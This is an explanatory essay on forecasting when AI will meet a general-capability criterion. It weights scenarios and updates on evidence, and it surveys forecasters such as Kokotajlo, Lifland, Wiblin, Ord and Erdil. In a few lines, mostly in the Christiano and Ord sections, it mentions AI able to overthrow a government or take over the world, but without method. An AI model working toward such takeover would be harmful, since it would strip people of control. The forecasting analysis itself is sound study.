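Extending a trend suggests that AI could meet the criterion within a few years, while counting the ideas still missing can put the date decades away. Nobody can yet show which method is right, but a forecaster can combine them by estimating how likely each is to be right and averaging their forecasts, weighted by those probabilities.

### A worked example

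The numbers here are an illustration, chosen only to show the method. They concern AI that solves unfamiliar, ill-defined problems about as well as competent professionals do, and they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. There are three cases:

- **Strong carry-over.** Skill at checkable tasks soon brings skill at unclear ones, so progress in coding is a fair guide to the rest.
- **A lag for messy work.** Present methods are enough, but unclear work trails by years because companies have to build judges and practice tasks for each kind of it.
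- **New ideas needed.** Present methods level off, and the date depends on discoveries that nobody has made.

Two forecasters, A and B, agree on the chances within each case but give the cases different weights.

| Case | Chance by end of 2030 | Chance by end of 2035 | A's weight | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong carry-over | 60% | 95% | 40% | 20% |
| A lag for messy work | 10% | 55% | 35% | 35% |
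| New ideas needed | 3% | 15% | 25% | 45% |
| **Combined, A** | **28%** | **61%** | | |
| **Combined, B** | **17%** | **45%** | | |

Each combined figure is a weighted average. A's chance for 2030, for example, is

0.40 × 60% + 0.35 × 10% + 0.25 × 3% = 28%

A's median is about 2034 and B's is after 2035, though B has moved only 20 points of weight from strong carry-over to new ideas. Studying the coding trend more closely would change either forecast less. If both raised their confidence in the trend from 60% to 80%, A's chance for 2030 would rise to 36% and B's to 21%.

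The methods in the last two sections can supply the chances within each case. The bottom row is close to the 2% by 2030 and 16% by 2035 that the formula for missing ideas gives for three ideas averaging six and a half years each. The top row would suit someone who expects Automated Coder (AC) around 2028 and the criterion to be met a year or two later. The middle row has the least evidence behind it, because nobody has measured whether AI performance on messy work is catching up.

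### How evidence should change the weights

A new result should raise the weight of the cases that made it likely and lower the others:

new weight = old weight × P(result if the case is true) / P(result)

In one test of carry-over, a developer keeps event planning out of training while adding more and more other kinds of work. Suppose A gives a clear rise in the event-planning score an 80% chance if carry-over is strong, 30% if messy work lags and 20% if new ideas are needed. If the score rises, A's weight on strong carry-over goes from 40% to 67%, and the combined chances become 43% by 2030 and 78% by 2035. If the score stays flat, that weight drops to 15%, and the combined chances become 15% by 2030 and 46% by 2035.

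A's two possible revised forecasts, weighted by how likely A thinks each outcome is, average out to the original forecast. So anyone who can tell in advance which way a result will change their forecast should already have revised it. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about the many forecasters who brought their dates forward in November 2026, after METR reported that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing fast internal progress for months, and he asks what people had expected METR to find. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had published its own estimate of a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as Mowshowitz notes in an earlier post. Outside confirmation was still informative, since a company may gain from sounding impressive, but it justified a smaller revision than a real surprise would have.

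### Kokotajlo and Lifland

Daniel Kokotajlo has published dated forecasts since 2021, when he wrote a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. In the summer of 2024, his median forecast for an intelligence explosion, a burst of rapid progress caused by AI doing AI research, was 2027. By the time *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept 2027 in the title because Kokotajlo still thought it was the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying.

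Kokotajlo's dates then moved later before moving earlier again. At the start of 2026, his median for AC was late 2029. In April it became mid-2028, a change the AI Futures Project attributed mainly to METR's time horizons. New models had stayed on the fast trend, so he cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. By August his AC median was November 2027, and he gave Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's November forecast of SAR in 2027 was a bigger change for Eli Lifland, whose median had been about 2030.

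Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast in November after their model failed to match the evidence. They infer from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times that month, and say that even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given this less than a 4% chance. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, and the median date for SAR in those was February 2027. When they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date was later. Simpler extrapolations ranged from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

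When a noisy measurement shows a result that a model had given a 4% chance, the measurement may be wrong too. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times the old pace, AI itself would contribute a speed-up of only about 1.24 times. The forecasters also couldn't establish why their model's forecast had missed.

### Wiblin's four uncertainties

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, forecasts when AI research and development will be fully automated. In January 2026 he would have been shocked to see it happen in 2027. In July he called 2027 "imaginable" and 2028 plausible, though he still thought it could take until the mid-2030s. Overall, his dates had moved about a year earlier. Useful agents had arrived sooner than he expected, AI companies' revenue had grown rapidly, and Anthropic was reporting faster research. A very large new model, Claude Mythos, had produced about six months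 of progress in three. He also dropped his belief that AI was becoming too expensive to run on long tasks, after a Redwood Research analysis found that its cost had stayed at around 3% of a person's. Only AI's poor record at messy real-world work pushed his dates later.

He thinks four open questions account for most of the disagreement between people who expect superintelligence in 2028 and people who expect it 15 to 25 years from now:

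1. How wide a range of skills does AI need before it can improve itself without people?
2. Do present models lack something essential, such as original insight or the ability to generalise far from their training data?
3. How much does training on checkable tasks improve work that nobody can check?
4. Would automating research speed it up much, or would a shortage of chips for experiments hold it back?

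Forecasters A and B differ on the second and third questions. The other two affect how long a lag would last, because AI researchers could shorten it only if they could work alone and had enough computing to test their ideas.

Wiblin's episode also shows how quickly an interpretation can go out of date. After the jump with Mythos, Anthropic's capabilities index had risen at its old rate for two months. He took this as a sign that the bigger model had caused a one-off gain, but warned that he had only two data points. By November METR had more data, including results from unreleased models, and it pointed to a lasting acceleration instead.

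### Patel, Erdil and Ord

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and that AI at least as good as the best experts in every field would follow by 2030. Progress in mathematics had impressed him most. He also cited METR's report and Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's research and development work, up from under 1% in February.

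Patel's date for every field therefore depends on his expectation that automated research will pack as much progress into a year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that the result will be general in the way people are. If that happens, weak carry-over in today's models hardly matters. Otherwise, his evidence supports an early date for research but is little help in dating when AI could advise the island council.

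Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who doubts this step. Kokotajlo thinks AI more competent than any human expert is more likely than not before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20%, and his median for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data could improve themselves fast enough to make about ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear once this self-improvement begins. Erdil thinks the evidence justifies only a 10% to 20% chance of it happening in the next three years.

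Erdil's forecast is shaped like a mixture. If his two events are roughly the same, he gives a 20% chance in the next two years and only another 30 percentage points over the following eleven or so. He thinks the fast route would probably become apparent soon, and that any other route will take much longer.

In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts should lead most people to spread their probability over a broad range of dates rather than adopt a short or long timeline. He told Wiblin (2026) in July that his median for transformative AI was 2038, and that he could not rule out its arriving within nine months. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that make science and technology advance at least twice as fast.

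Part of Ord's reason for expecting a delay applies directly to ill-defined work. He compares a hypothetical AI that has become extraordinarily intelligent inside a data centre to a brilliant new graduate. It would be the best applicant for any entry-level job, but it would not know how a particular company works or have lived through a business cycle, and no number of copies can experience events that haven't happened yet. He guesses that reaching a senior level could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists 14 common mistakes, the first of which is assuming that AI research consists only of small improvements that anyone can measure.

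Disagreement arguably justifies a broad forecast only when the people who disagree are about equally well informed. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic, and most of their critics have seen only the redacted report, but what METR learned there concerns the pace of research. Nobody on either side has comparable evidence about carry-over to ill-defined work, so Ord's advice to keep the forecast broad seems sound on that question.

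Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, gives one of the most alarming recent forecasts. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he sees a one in three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. The table compares the events forecast for these dates with the criterion.

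| Forecaster | Event | Newest forecast | Compared with the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI research fully automated | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 (November 2026) | Narrower |
| Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | Median 2027 (November 2026) | Narrower |
| Wiblin | AI research fully automated | Plausible in 2028 (July 2026) | Narrower |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year (November 2026) | Much stricter |
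| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 (November 2026) | Stricter |
| Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038 (July 2026) | Much stricter |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 (November 2026) | Stricter |

None of these forecasters predicts when AI will meet the criterion itself. Lifland's 2027 and Erdil's 2040 differ partly because Lifland is predicting when AI could replace one company's researchers, while Erdil is predicting when it could replace everyone.

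### How good past forecasts were

Many forecasts have underestimated the pace of AI progress. According to Forethought, the average Metaculus forecast for general AI went from about 50 years away to about 5 over a five-year period, so the expected date moved some 40 years earlier. Wiblin quotes Christiano as saying in March that progress was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected in 2021. The programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would take another decade to work properly, but two months later he described them as a powerful alien tool.

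A well-known forecast by Ajeya Cotra shows how one bad input can throw off a careful forecast. Cotra estimated how much computing general AI would need and when someone could afford it. In a review quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, Scott Alexander finds that she and the researcher Tom Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computing. But they assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, and the actual gain was 200%. Over five years, that is a 243-fold gain instead of a fourfold one. Cotra had taken the 30% figure mainly from a single paper about one image-recognition task.

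Other forecasts have been too early. Dario Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said that this had happened at Anthropic and that people had read too much into his words. But Mowshowitz, who agrees with Amodei on much else, judges the prediction "clearly wrong".

*AI 2027* has had the most thorough grading. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found reality about a month behind the scenario after its first half-year, and noted that the predictions for that period were the easiest to verify. The scenario's own team first estimated progress at 65% of the scenario's pace, then at 70% to 90% in August 2026. Astral Codex Ten had presented the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, so progress at three quarters of its speed is still quick compared with what most of the team expected.

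The measures behind the overall grade differ widely. Second Thoughts points out that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI's speed-up of research had reached only 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue, another sign of usefulness, had since overtaken the prediction. Then in November the authors estimated that AI's contribution to progress was ahead of the scenario. Estimates of this measure, the most important one, are probably poor, since they went from far behind the scenario to ahead of it within months. Naam, using data from inside OpenAI and Google, calculates that the scenario overstated the length of real tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100.

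Nearly all graded forecasts concern benchmarks, money, chips or code. Doing well on those is little evidence that a forecaster can estimate the chance that AI will meet the criterion once it can replace programmers. That is a conditional forecast, and skill at ordinary forecasting may not extend to it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on what would happen if a particular side won, they did significantly worse.

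If 2027 is quiet, forecasters who thought it might be dramatic should lose some credibility. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, expects some people to go further and say that such a year discredits all of them. Suppose a reader trusts two people equally, one who gave an event in 2027 a 55% chance and one who gave it 10%. If the event doesn't happen, the first had given that outcome 45% and the second 90%, so the reader should now trust the second twice as much as the first. By the same reasoning, if nothing has met the criterion by the end of 2030, forecaster A's chance for 2035 should fall from 61% to 46%.

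### Errors to watch for

People often quote a proxy event's date as the date of general AI. This makes the criterion look closer than the forecaster believes it is if the proxy is AC or SAR, and further away if it is transformative AI or full automation. Quoting a forecast without its assumption that nobody slows AI down always makes the date too early.

Changing the definition after AI has passed a test usually pushes the date later. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel no longer treats olympiad gold as a sign of general AI, though he was inclined to in 2023. That was a reasonable lesson, because winning the medal turned out to take less general ability than he had supposed. A reader can tell such lessons from excuses by checking whether the original definition included the newly demanded ability. The two-part criterion always required ill-defined problems, so pointing out that a puzzle score doesn't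 cover them leaves the definition unchanged. Companies are tempted to loosen the definition until a present model fits, which brings the date forward.

Copying has no fixed direction, but it makes forecasters as a group look surer than they should be. If the errors of n forecasters have a correlation of r with one another, their average is worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasts. Five people whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. In November, many prominent forecasters revised their dates after reading the same redacted report. Mother Jones describes the nonprofits that worry most about AI as a small world, and notes that Cotra, who works at METR, and Christiano are married. Since almost everyone in this group has lately moved towards earlier dates, copying has probably pushed others in that direction too.

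Quoting a median without its spread leads to bad plans, even if the date itself is unbiased. Forecaster A's median is 2034, with a 28% chance of success by 2030 and a 39% chance that it takes until after 2035. A government that prepared only for 2034 would be too late in more than a quarter of cases. Ord recommends that people specialise, with some working on what would help if AI came next year and others on treaties and institutions that may need a decade. Mowshowitz, who expects much earlier dates, similarly warns against plans that would fail if the crucial events came in 2027 and plans that would fail if they didn't.

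### Results that should move the forecast

Since the weights matter most, the most useful results are those that the three cases predict differently.

- **Much earlier:** scores on a kind of work that a developer kept out of training rise steadily as it adds other kinds.
- **Earlier:** an AI-run shop or café makes a profit and holds its own against human managers with similar premises and money. Wiblin says that profitable AI-run shops would change his mind a good deal.
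- **Earlier:** models begin to have sudden insights that recast a whole problem, which nobody trains them to have, or mathematicians take up concepts that a model introduced. Either would take weight from the case in which new ideas are needed.
- **Later:** scores on checkable tasks climb for another year while success at OpenAI's harder kinds of research work, such as building training environments, stays near its October level of 29%.
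- **Earlier for AC, but only slightly for the criterion:** AI company staff would give up more and more colleagues to keep their coding agents. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would have traded 40% of the team's headcount to keep them for three months.
- **Almost no change:** AI proves another famous conjecture. All three cases predict that it will.
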